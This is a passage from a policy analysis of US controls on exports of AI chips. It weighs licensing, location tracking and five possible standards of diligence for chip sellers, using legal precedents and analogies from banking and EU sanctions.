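| November rule, renting | Seller or data centre: get a licence above 12 million TPP | 17 February 2027 for existing rentals | Penalties, or no future chips for existing rentals | In force |
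| Chip Security Act | Commerce: require a way to verify diversion | One year after enactment | No penalty for Commerce in the passages Rehman quotes | Passed committee; expected in the NDAA |
| AI Overwatch Act | Commerce: refuse Blackwell sales to China | At least 18 months | An unlicensed sale would violate the EAR | Passed committee; expected in the NDAA |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | BIS: run a reward programme | Not given in Warner's announcement | Nobody has to report | Passed the Senate |

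### The case for licensing by destination

The best argument for requiring licences is that the government may know things about a buyer that no seller can find out. In 2024, server makers were free to keep supplying Megaspeed while the Commerce Department was investigating it. If those sales had needed licences, BIS could have delayed or refused the licences without telling every seller about a secret investigation. McGuire thinks Megaspeed illustrates the risks of "outsourcing export control enforcement to private companies".

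A licence application also records how many chips the seller intended to send to a building, which helps inspectors, who often do not know how many it should contain. BIS can attach conditions to the licence, such as an inspection after delivery.

H100 shipments to Malaysia or Singapore now need a licence or an exempt American buyer, so customs officers have a reason to stop a shipment that has neither, even if it is accurately declared.

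In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, supported the rule as a way of closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years". The word "loopholes" fits renting better than smuggling, because much of the renting was open and most lawyers considered it legal, so restricting it required a new rule.

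But Commerce may not act promptly on the intelligence it holds. It took about 17 months after inspecting Megaspeed to blacklist the company. It also approved H200-class chips for companies that the Defense Department had linked to China's military. Many supporters of the November rule also support the AI Overwatch Act, which is based on distrust of Commerce's licensing decisions. These positions are consistent, because even an unreliable reviewer may catch some bad orders that sellers would have accepted, although a licence does not guarantee that the buyer is safe.

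### Delay, workload and new routes

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule does not give the evidence against each country, and asks how much of the problem BIS could have solved by enforcing the existing controls better.

The public record supports listing some of the countries. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand appear repeatedly in the criminal cases, and Megaspeed had imported large numbers of chips into Indonesia. Brazil does not appear in any of the routes prosecutors have made public. BIS may have secret evidence, but Brazilian companies cannot answer evidence they have not seen, and their government cannot tell what it must fix to get off the list.

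Closer scrutiny also burdens honest buyers. Analysts warned that it could slow Malaysia's data-centre industry, which has attracted nearly $100 billion since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Some financing there has already stalled. The American exemption makes the delay harder to defend to these buyers because it gives their American competitors an advantage unrelated to conduct.

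BIS's workload will depend more on the number of buyers than on the number of chips. Nvidia and AMD requested more than 3.4 million chips for companies with Chinese ties in only 21 applications. A few large cloud companies in Johor might need no more paperwork than that. Hundreds of universities, banks and small resellers each ordering a few servers would need much more, though each order is worth less to a smuggler. Reviewing every application with equal care would leave BIS less time for cases like Megaspeed, but approving small orders quickly would give smugglers an incentive to split theirs.

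Smugglers can also route chips through other countries, and C4ADS has already documented shipments through India, which is not one of the five. BIS can add destinations to the rule, and it has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the American export-control system. But smugglers can register a company in a new country within days, and BIS took about three years to close the remote-access gap after noticing it.

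Moving to another country is still expensive for a large operation. A smuggler who wants thousands of chips needs a plausible data centre, a bank and people who know the local customs service. Licensing may therefore be most effective against schemes that depend on a convincing foreign buyer. It is least effective when smugglers never declare the chips. Hao Global's chips allegedly left New York declared as "adapters" bound for Canada, and a licence requirement for Malaysia would not have changed that declaration.

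The rule also does not cover sales inside the United States, including those to Aivres, which Inspur partly owns. Aivres now needs a licence to send the chips on to most buyers in Malaysia, which partly closes this gap, but the requirement does not stop an American buyer who intends to smuggle the chips by lying to customs.

### What the industry says

According to McGuire, Jensen Huang defended Nvidia by telling senators that he could not be held accountable for which companies his customers sold chips to. If he is right, that is a good argument for licences, because somebody with more information than the chip designer has to look at the later buyers.

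In September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill, according to Mills (2026) in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the technology for mandatory tracking was untested and might not work. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to leave the chip measures out of the bill to avoid harming the American AI chip industry.

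These objections rest on a view that the Trump administration has largely shared. As Lawfare summarises it, selling chips to China earns American companies billions and the Treasury a 25 per cent tariff, while refusing to sell leaves the market to Chinese manufacturers. This is an argument about which sales to allow, not a reason to tolerate diversion, which puts chips in China without earning the Treasury any tariff.

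The industry is also divided over the Chip Security Act. In June 2026 a group of companies wrote in support of it, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Other industry groups feared that tracking would reduce sales abroad, but the signatories strongly disagreed. Supporters of the bill argue that tracking would let sellers supply Malaysia and Indonesia with less fear of the chips moving on to China. If BIS trusted location checks, it could approve licences faster for buyers that accept them, and a Malaysian data centre operator might then prefer tracking to a longer wait for a licence.

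## What standard of diligence exporters could reasonably be held to

Licences and tracking rules leave open how much a seller should have to find out for itself. Under present law it can generally rely on what a customer says until something looks suspicious, and it answers for a customer's later diversion only if it had "knowledge" of it. The argument for asking more has five premises:

- Diversion does serious harm.
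- Sellers can foresee it.
- They can reduce it at a tolerable cost.
- They profit from the sales.
- Nobody else can do the job as well.

### Harm and foresight

The US government has made the first premise harder to defend by charging a 25 per cent fee on H200 sales to China, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought every H200 there was a serious danger. A seller could fairly ask why it should spend heavily to keep a chip out of China when a competitor can sell the same chip there under licence.

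But a licence names the recipient, while a smuggled chip can go to anyone, including a weapons laboratory. The government also still presumes it will refuse licences for Blackwells. Order size matters too. CNAS cites a smuggler who reportedly handled servers containing 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, for one customer. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so a single order of that size can be enough to train a serious model. The premise holds best for large orders of the most advanced chips, and less well for a university's second-hand server.

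Jensen Huang told senators that smuggling happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", The Korea Times reported. Nvidia may know that somebody is smuggling its chips without being able to tell which sales will lead to smuggling. That is a good reason not to blame it for one particular chip, but it still has reason to take precautions, just as carmakers fit seat belts without knowing which cars will crash.

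Huang's phrase also doesn't describe Megaspeed, which was a certified Nvidia partner. What a seller could foresee depends on the date. Nvidia had much less information when it certified Megaspeed in 2023 than after May 2025, when BIS published its red flags for advanced chips. A month later, CNAS described smugglers who used overseas shell companies and relabelled shipments as tea or toys. After that, no large seller could call those methods unforeseeable.

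### Cost, profit and who is best placed

Huang (2026) was right to say in his written testimony that "no company alone can stop smuggling" because it is too complex, but a standard of diligence assumes only that sellers can reduce it. The California company that turned down an order for 750 servers apparently did so with ordinary compliance controls.

A more serious problem is that a smuggler refused by one seller can try the next, so the careful seller loses the order and the chips may reach China anyway. This favors a rule that binds all sellers over asking any one company to be more careful than its rivals.

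A rule requiring companies to trace the minerals in their supply chains provides some evidence on cost. Companies spent an average of €30,000 to €70,000 a year on tracing once their systems were running, according to the Tax Observatory's *Supply Chain Due Diligence*. The rule changed where they bought their minerals, though the study also warns of evasion through "legal havens". A server maker with billions in sales could easily afford such sums. Checks on chip buyers would probably cost more, however, because chip smugglers are usually more determined to deceive than mineral suppliers.

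The profit from a chip sale is a reason to make sellers bear the cost of checking buyers, but it isn't evidence that they are to blame when a check fails. A seller would have earned the same if the chip had stayed in Malaysia instead of being diverted to China, and when chips are scarce, it could have sold that chip to someone else. However, a salesperson competing for a large order has a reason not to look too closely at the buyer, and the company can pay for checks out of the revenue.

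The last premise is false as stated, because governments can compare many sellers' filings and a data centre's operator knows more about its renters than any seller does. But sellers do have some advantages. They can refuse to deliver until the buyer lets them inspect its building, they hold the serial numbers, and they receive the repair requests. These advantages support requiring sellers to do what they do best, but not requiring them to guarantee that no chips are diverted.

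### Five possible standards

The standards below differ in what the seller has to do wrong before it is liable.

- Actual knowledge: the seller must not sell if it knows that the buyer will divert the chips.
- Reasonable care: it must also not sell if a careful seller in its place would have found out.
- Fixed checks: it must complete a published list of checks, which gets longer for riskier orders. It is liable for skipping a check, whether or not anybody diverts the chips.
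- Continuing duty: after the sale it must be able to account for the chips, follow up any that go missing, stop supplying a buyer that cannot explain the gap, and tell BIS.
- Strict liability: it is liable for any diversion, however careful it was.

The actual-knowledge standard would be weaker than present law, which counts awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge and can count wilful avoidance of the facts as knowledge too. B4Ukraine's *EU Technology Trade Sanctions on Russia* proposes a threshold between present law and reasonable care, under which European exporters would need a licence for certain goods if they had "reasonable cause to suspect" a military use in an embargoed country. This would cover a seller that had the warning signs and failed to infer a military use, but not one that had never looked for them.

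Under a reasonable-care standard, the seller's own state of mind matters less. Huang told the Senate that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough. Senator Katie Britt suggested that his mistakes came from arrogance, not naivety (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A court applying reasonable care would have to decide what a careful chip company would have seen, but not which of these explanations was right.

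A group of Ukrainians is trying to hold American chip companies to something like this standard. In December 2025 they sued Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser Electronics over chips in Russian missiles and drones. The plaintiffs allege that the companies sold to third parties they "knew or should have known" were supplying Russia, according to Curriden (2025) in *Lawsuits*. The alleged failures include ignoring government advisories and making high-risk sales, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas Instruments accused of enabling Ukrainian bombing deaths*.

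At a hearing in May 2026, lawyers for the companies argued that the plaintiffs had not linked the chips in particular weapons to misconduct by the companies, and that federal export law rules out a negligence claim under Texas law. Judge Sidney Fitzwater asked, "How do we know what ordinary care is?" The plaintiffs' lawyer answered, "Expert testimony and common sense" (Curriden 2026, *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*).

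A reasonable-care standard can adapt to new smuggling methods, but an exporter may learn what the standard required only after losing a case. This uncertainty is a problem for compliance officers, who have to decide whether to ship long before a court rules.

AI chip smuggling rarely has an identifiable victim who could sue, so BIS would have to enforce a reasonable-care standard unless Congress let private people do it. CNAS has proposed "qui tam" lawsuits, in which a private person sues a violator on the government's behalf and keeps part of the penalty. These suits could produce rulings that clarify what reasonable care means, but they could also be expensive to litigate.

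### The barge test

American courts have a well-known way to judge how much care is enough. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit federal appeals ruling about a barge that sank in New York harbour in 1944.

A tug's deckhand and a "harbormaster" who worked for the shipping company Grace Line adjusted the ropes that held a row of barges to a pier. The row broke loose, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in one barge, the *Anna C*. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was also at fault for having nobody aboard.

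Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the gravity of the injury if it did (*L*), and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). The owner is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability multiplied by the injury (*B* < *P* × *L*). If a precaution costs $100 and removes a 1 per cent chance of a $50,000 loss, the owner should take it, because the expected loss is $500.

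The court held that the barge's owner should have had somebody aboard during the working day, in a harbour crowded with wartime traffic. It refused to lay down a general rule. Hand noted that the danger is greater when a storm is coming, and that an attendant must be able to leave the barge at times.

The ruling partly supports those who want more diligence from chip sellers. The barge's owner had to bear part of the loss, even though other people's mistakes had set it adrift, because the owner should have expected hasty work in a busy harbour. But smuggling is deliberate, unlike the harbormaster's carelessness. Hand mentioned an earlier case in which the court excused the owner of an unattended boat that boys had maliciously untied. A smuggled server has more in common with that boat than with the *Anna C*. However, Chinese buyers will pay well for Blackwells at any time, so a seller has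 far more reason to expect smuggling than a boat owner has to expect boys to untie a boat on a whim.

### The test applied to location verification

*B* should be weighed only against the harm that the precaution would prevent. If location verification would stop a fifth of diversions, *B* should be compared with a fifth of *P* × *L*. More generally, a seller should use a precaution if *B* < *r* × *P* × *L*, where *r* is the share of diversions it would prevent.

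The burden is the easiest part to estimate. For a million exported chips followed for four years, the servers that time the chips' replies would cost $50 million, or $50 per chip, at the top of the range Avellar and Grunewald cite. Writing the firmware would add about $1 per chip. None of the sources gives a cost for following up suspicious replies or for the trouble to owners. Adding an assumed $149 for these brings the total to $200 per chip.

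A reasonable middle figure for the probability is 3 per cent, Epoch AI's estimate of the smuggled share of all AI computing power. The smuggled share of exported chips should be higher, because many chips never leave the United States. The 20 per cent figure for *r* is a guess, because nobody has measured it. Smugglers can leave chips switched off, and some could tamper with the timing.

The remaining term, harm, has no market price, so it is easier to calculate how much harm one diverted chip would have to do for the precaution to be worth its cost. That minimum is *B* ÷ (*r* × *P*).

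| Chips covered | Probability of diversion | Share prevented | Harm per diverted chip needed to justify the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exports, sceptical view | 1% | 10% | $200,000 |
| All exports, middle view | 3% | 20% | $33,000 |
| New cloud companies in risky places | 10% | 20% | $10,000 |
| The same, if owners must respond | 10% | 50% | $4,000 |

The last two rows assume that the servers also cover the other chips. If they covered only 100,000 risky chips, the burden would be about $660 per chip, and the harm needed to justify it would rise to roughly $33,000 and $13,000.

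Two prices give a rough idea of how much one chip might matter, though neither measures harm. The order CNAS cites works out at $50,000 per H100, including the rest of the server, so access was worth at least that much to a buyer in China. The harm to others could be far greater if the buyer designs weapons, or nothing if it uses the chips to recommend products to shoppers. The other price is the American fee on H200s, about $7,500 on a $30,000 chip. The administration evidently thought that the fee, plus the commercial and strategic gains it expected, outweighed the harm from a licensed sale.

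The precaution passes in every row except the sceptical one at $50,000 per chip, but only in the last row at $7,500. The test therefore supports location verification for new cloud companies in risky places under most of these assumptions. It supports verification for every exported chip only if the harm from a diverted chip is about equal to its purchase price.

The calculation may understate the cost of tracking because it leaves out customers who might buy elsewhere because they dislike being tracked. It also understates the benefit of preventing large diversions, because it treats the harm from 10,000 chips as 10,000 times the harm from one, when 10,000 chips in one building can do things that the same number scattered around the country cannot.

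The result also depends on when the sale took place. Nvidia released its Fleet Intelligence software in May 2026, so a server maker could not have required customers to run it in 2024. Nvidia arguably should have built it sooner, since the proposal had been public since 2024, but that criticism does not extend to everyone who sold its chips.

### Four cases

The five standards give different answers in four imaginary cases, each of which ends with servers in China.

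In the first case, a buyer in Johor has clean paperwork, which the landlord, the electricity company and the bank all confirm, but the buyer secretly ships the servers out after they arrive. In the second, a server maker's head of sales knows where the servers are going and gets his company's compliance holds lifted. In the third, a year-old cloud company with $5 million in the bank orders $1 billion of servers, and the server maker accepts a signed statement without asking who is paying. In the fourth, an honest Malaysian manufacturer sells a used server to a dealer, who sells it to a second dealer, who knowingly sells it to a company in Shenzhen.

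Whoever knowingly sends the servers to China is liable under every standard. The table shows who else would be.

| Standard | Clean paperwork | Colluding staff | New buyer, huge order | Three resales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Nobody | Head of sales; the company, if his knowledge counts as its own | Nobody | Nobody |
| Reasonable care | Nobody | Head of sales; the company, if sound controls would have stopped him | Server maker | First dealer, if it ignored warning signs |
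| Fixed checks | Nobody | Head of sales; the company, if anyone skipped or faked a check | Server maker, if the list covers funding | Any seller that skipped a check |
| Continuing duty | Server maker, if it ignores missing chips | The company, if it ignores missing chips | Server maker, if it ignores missing chips | Whoever had to keep track of the server |
| Strict liability | Server maker | Head of sales and the company | Server maker | Server maker, manufacturer and first dealer |

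The clean-paperwork case counts against strict liability. The server maker has already asked everyone worth asking, so a penalty could only lead it to sell less, or to sell only to companies it has known for years. A continuing duty would be more useful. It would not punish the server maker for having been fooled, but would require it to notice within a few months that 2,000 servers had stopped responding.

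A list of required checks works least well when staff collude with smugglers, because an insider can falsify the answers. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege false leases and a "friendly" auditor, both of which would help someone pass such checks. *Carroll Towing* suggests that a court applying a reasonable care standard might hold the employer responsible, since the judges held Grace Line responsible for its harbormaster's negligence. But the question is harder when an employee deliberately deceives his own compliance department than when he is careless. Location data from an independent organisation would help, because the head of sales could not edit them.

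The third case resembles Megaspeed, although nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted chips, and Nvidia may have asked more questions than the hypothetical seller does. Jensen Huang told senators that he met Alice Huang in late 2023 at a dinner for cloud customers, where almost all the executives were with young companies, according to the transcript published by Decoding Fox News. His point is fair, because nobody could start a cloud business if sellers had to refuse every new company. But a careful seller would worry less about the buyer's age than about the gap between $5 million and $1 billion, and about what whoever covered the difference was getting in return.

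Fixed checks would let BIS act sooner in this case, an advantage the table doesn't show. BIS could penalise the server maker for not asking about the money even if every server was still in Johor, whereas under reasonable care or strict liability it would first have to establish that somebody had diverted the chips, which can take years.

In a case with three resales, the server maker sold to an honest company that used the machine for its own business. Strict liability would punish both for what a stranger did later. A continuing duty could cover the case, but only if the rules make clear who must track the server after each resale. Otherwise the server maker would be responsible for a server it no longer had any right to ask about.

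### What strict liability has going for it

Economists have a reasonable argument for strict liability. A seller penalized for every diversion will take any precaution that costs less than the penalties it avoids. BIS would not have to list the required checks or argue about what a careful seller would have done, and sellers, who know their own business, would look for the cheapest checks themselves.

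The argument depends on penalties that match the harm, adjusted for undetected diversions. For AI chips, both the harm and the detection rate are guesses. At the present civil maximum of twice the transaction's value, a seller facing a 3 per cent risk of diversion would expect penalties worth 6 per cent of its sales if BIS caught every case, and 1.5 per cent if BIS caught a quarter. For sales to a group of buyers with a 10 per cent risk, the figures are 20 and 5 per cent. Sellers might charge those buyers more or stop serving them.

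Strict liability would also discourage sellers from checking for diversion. Any missing chip that a server maker discovered would be evidence against it, giving it good reason not to install tracking software. BIS could soften this effect by reducing penalties for sellers that report, but a seller that expected no penalty if nobody checked would still prefer not to report.

### What banks' checks have produced

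Banks have worked under something like the fixed-checks standard for decades. American banks have to identify their customers and, under a rule in force since 2018, generally ask company customers to name anyone who owns at least a quarter of the business. They also monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the Treasury. Regulators can punish a bank for poor controls without showing that it meant to help a criminal. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to failing to maintain adequate controls, among other offences, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. It had left most of its transactions unmonitored for years.

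Anti-money-laundering rules are expensive to follow, especially for small banks. The Government Accountability Office looked at 11 banks in 2020 and found that compliance took up a larger share of costs at the smaller ones. Banks send the Treasury millions of suspicious activity reports a year. Critics say banks file many of these mainly to protect themselves in case a customer turns out to be a criminal. Banks have also dropped whole categories of customer, such as money-transfer firms and charities, partly because checking them costs more than they bring in.

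Chip sellers could avoid some of the weaknesses of banks' customer checks. A large bank has millions of customers and can spend very little on each, so it relies on forms and software. A server maker about to sell $500 million of equipment to one company can afford to send an engineer to visit the customer. But a bank continues to see what its customer does after opening the account, while a server maker does not have that view after a sale. A chip seller that copied only the banks' identity checks, without any continued monitoring, could still be fooled by a well-prepared shell company.

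### Europe's rules for goods that could reach Russia

The European Union has gone further than the United States in writing obligations for sellers whose customers might resell their goods. It was responding to a similar problem, as European electronics kept turning up in Russian weapons after passing through other countries.

Since March 2024, EU exporters of certain sensitive goods have had to include a ban on re-export to Russia in new contracts. The rule covers aviation goods, firearms and "common high priority" items such as integrated circuits, but not sales to partner countries such as the United States and Japan. The European Commission's *"No Re-export to Russia" Clause* (2024) offers a template. The buyer promises not to send the goods to Russia, to use its "best efforts" to stop later resellers from doing so, and to monitor those resellers. It must answer the seller's questions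 about compliance within two weeks. If it breaks these promises, the seller can end the contract and claim a penalty.

A clause like this would be worth having in chip contracts. It would give a server maker the right to ask about a resale, which it may otherwise lack, and give the next seller in the chain a reason to bind its own customer. European exporters must also tell the authorities as soon as they learn of a breach, which American exporters need not do.

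But a contract does little to stop someone who never planned to keep it. Janford Realtor would presumably have signed one, and a shell company with no assets can't pay a penalty. Such clauses also easily become boilerplate that people may stop reading carefully. Kyocera, a Japanese maker of ceramics and electronics, has the Commission's template on its German website with the bracketed blanks for the parties' names still in it, though that may just be a reference copy.

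A second European duty is closer to reasonable care. Exporters of common high priority items must assess the risk that their goods will end up in Russia and have procedures to manage it, in proportion to their own nature and size. The matching rule for Belarus, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 8ga* (2024), requires exporters to document these assessments and keep them up to date.

The European Commission's *Enhanced Due Diligence for Operators Manufacturing and/or Trading with CHP Items* (2025) says there is "no one-size-fits-all model". It does list warning signs, and several would suit AI chips:

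- The customer is newly established.
- It shares an address with many other companies.
- Its ultimate owner changed shortly before or after the sanctions began.
- Its chief executive is never available to talk.

The warning about a change of owner could have applied to Megaspeed in 2023.

National authorities can check whether exporters have these procedures. If goods then turn up in Russia, the authorities may treat a failure to do adequate checks as a violation in itself. An exporter that did no checks therefore cannot use ignorance as a defense, though one that checked properly and was deceived should be safe from liability. This distinction is sensible, and it would treat the clean-paperwork case and the new buyer differently.

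The European Commission's guidance says that an exporter can treat the risk of diversion as managed if its checks found no red flags. Copying this part would be a mistake, because careless checks also find no red flags.

The EU's "best efforts" duty, sometimes cited as a model for chip sellers, applies to foreign companies that a European firm owns or controls, not to its customers. The phrase means a "high degree of effort" and all actions that are "necessary and feasible", according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes new best efforts guidance for Russia and Belarus sanctions* (2025). What is feasible depends on how much control the firm actually has. Oppenhoff's *New EU Commission FAQs on the "Best Efforts" Obligation in Art. 8a* explains that companies found it hard to tell what the duty required even for their own subsidiaries.

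Nvidia cannot appoint a customer's directors, so a best-efforts duty would require less of it than of a company with that power. Its main power over customers is to refuse them more chips, so the duty would make the most sense where buyers depend on future supply.

### Whether sellers should get a safe harbour

A safe harbour would protect a seller that had completed specified steps, even if the buyer turned out to be a smuggler. It would settle Judge Fitzwater's question in advance. It would also give companies a reason to pay for checks beyond the minimum, because they would know what protection those checks gave them.

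Smugglers who can forge financial records could use a published list of checks to learn what else to prepare. A safe harbour therefore works better if it depends on evidence the buyer cannot produce alone. A server maker might earn protection by getting the electricity company to confirm the supply, having someone watch the installation, and making the buyer accept location checks run by an outside organisation.

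The protection should also end when the facts change. A seller that did everything right in January but gets a repair request from Hong Kong in June should not be able to keep shipping under that protection. European law has a similarly conditional protection for the subsidiaries duty. A firm can invoke the non-liability clause only if it shows that it did appropriate due diligence, according to Hughes Hubbard's *European Commission Releases FAQs on the “Best Effort” Obligation under EU Sanctions* (2024).

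### Designer, server maker and reseller

In *Carroll Towing*, the judges split the loss from a barge's sinking equally among the barge's owner, Grace Line and the tug company. Sharing responsibility also suits a supply chain in which no company sees every stage.

Only the chip designer can build location features into the chip, and it knows every serial number. It can also see when a suspicious customer moves from one server maker to another. It would be reasonable to expect Nvidia to provide the tracking system and to warn the companies that sell its chips about buyers it has blocked. CNAS also wanted chip companies to require their distributors to check customers as thoroughly as the chip companies do. It would be less reasonable to expect Nvidia to investigate the owners of every company that buys four servers from Dell.

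The server maker takes the order and arranges the delivery, so it should do the main checks on the buyer's owners, funding and building. It can limit deliveries of large orders to the site where the buyer will install them. When it sells through a distributor, it should still learn the end user's name, but it could let the distributor visit the site.

A reseller is closest to the end user and has the least money. A small one might sell ten servers a year for $2.5 million and keep 5 per cent, or $125,000. If compliance cost it €70,000, the top of the minerals range, it would lose more than half of that. Its duties have to be simpler: visiting the site, passing the information up the chain, and getting a written promise from the next buyer. A reseller that knowingly sold to a buyer in Shenzhen would still have little excuse.

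Tracing a chip's whole ownership history would depend on invoices from dozens of firms in different countries. A registry that records only who has the chip now would be easier to keep, provided that each seller has to report the next owner.

### The small buyer's problem

Checking a customer costs roughly the same for a small order as for a large one. If a proper investigation of a new customer costs $20,000, it adds 8 per cent to the price of a single $250,000 server and 0.004 per cent to the price of a $500 million order. A server maker held to a strict standard of diligence would stop selling to a hospital in Penang that wants one server long before it stopped selling to a cloud company in Johor that places the $500 million order, although the cloud company could divert far more chips.

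Exempting small orders would solve this, but smugglers would then split their purchases into small orders. Fifty shell companies that each bought five eight-chip servers would have 2,000 chips between them. Sellers would therefore have to add up orders that share an owner, a source of money or a delivery address. They would catch only the links they could see, so BIS or the chip designer, which in practice are the ones able to see several sellers' orders, would have to look for the rest.

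A cheaper way to protect small buyers is to let them choose how to prove they are legitimate. A hospital, for example, could skip most of the paperwork by running the location software, or it could rent computing power from a larger company that has already passed the checks. Both options have drawbacks (a hospital may not want its patients' data on another company's machines), but both are better than refusing to sell to small buyers.

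### Where the arguments lead

The five premises support a combination of standards. Before a sale, every seller should have to complete fixed checks, with more required for larger and riskier orders. For large orders of the most advanced chips, someone should also have to account for the chips after the sale. Sellers should still owe a general duty of reasonable care, so that a completed form is no defence for one that ignored obvious warning signs. Prosecutors should still have to prove wilfulness before anyone is sent to prison.

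Strict liability for what later owners do is hard to justify. It would penalize sellers who could not have prevented the diversion, push honest small buyers out of the market, and reward companies that avoided finding out where their chips were. The narrower strict liability that already exists for exporting without a required licence is easier to defend, because the seller can check where it is sending the goods.

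This conclusion depends on four assumptions. The first is that a diverted chip of the most advanced kind does harm at least comparable to its price. The second is that location checks still work when a determined owner tries to defeat them, which small demonstrations cannot show. The third is that the duty binds every competing seller, and the fourth is that BIS has enough people to read the reports and act on them.

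If the checks are easy to defeat, the continuing duty loses most of its value and inspections would have to replace it, at much greater cost. If BIS lacks the staff, fixed checks will produce many files that nobody reads, as they often have in banks.

Present law and the November licences should satisfy people who think a few thousand more Blackwells in China would make little difference. Anyone who thinks one large cluster there could be catastrophic has reason to want more than any of the five standards requires, because even a perfectly careful seller will sometimes be fooled. They would do better to argue for selling fewer of these chips abroad.
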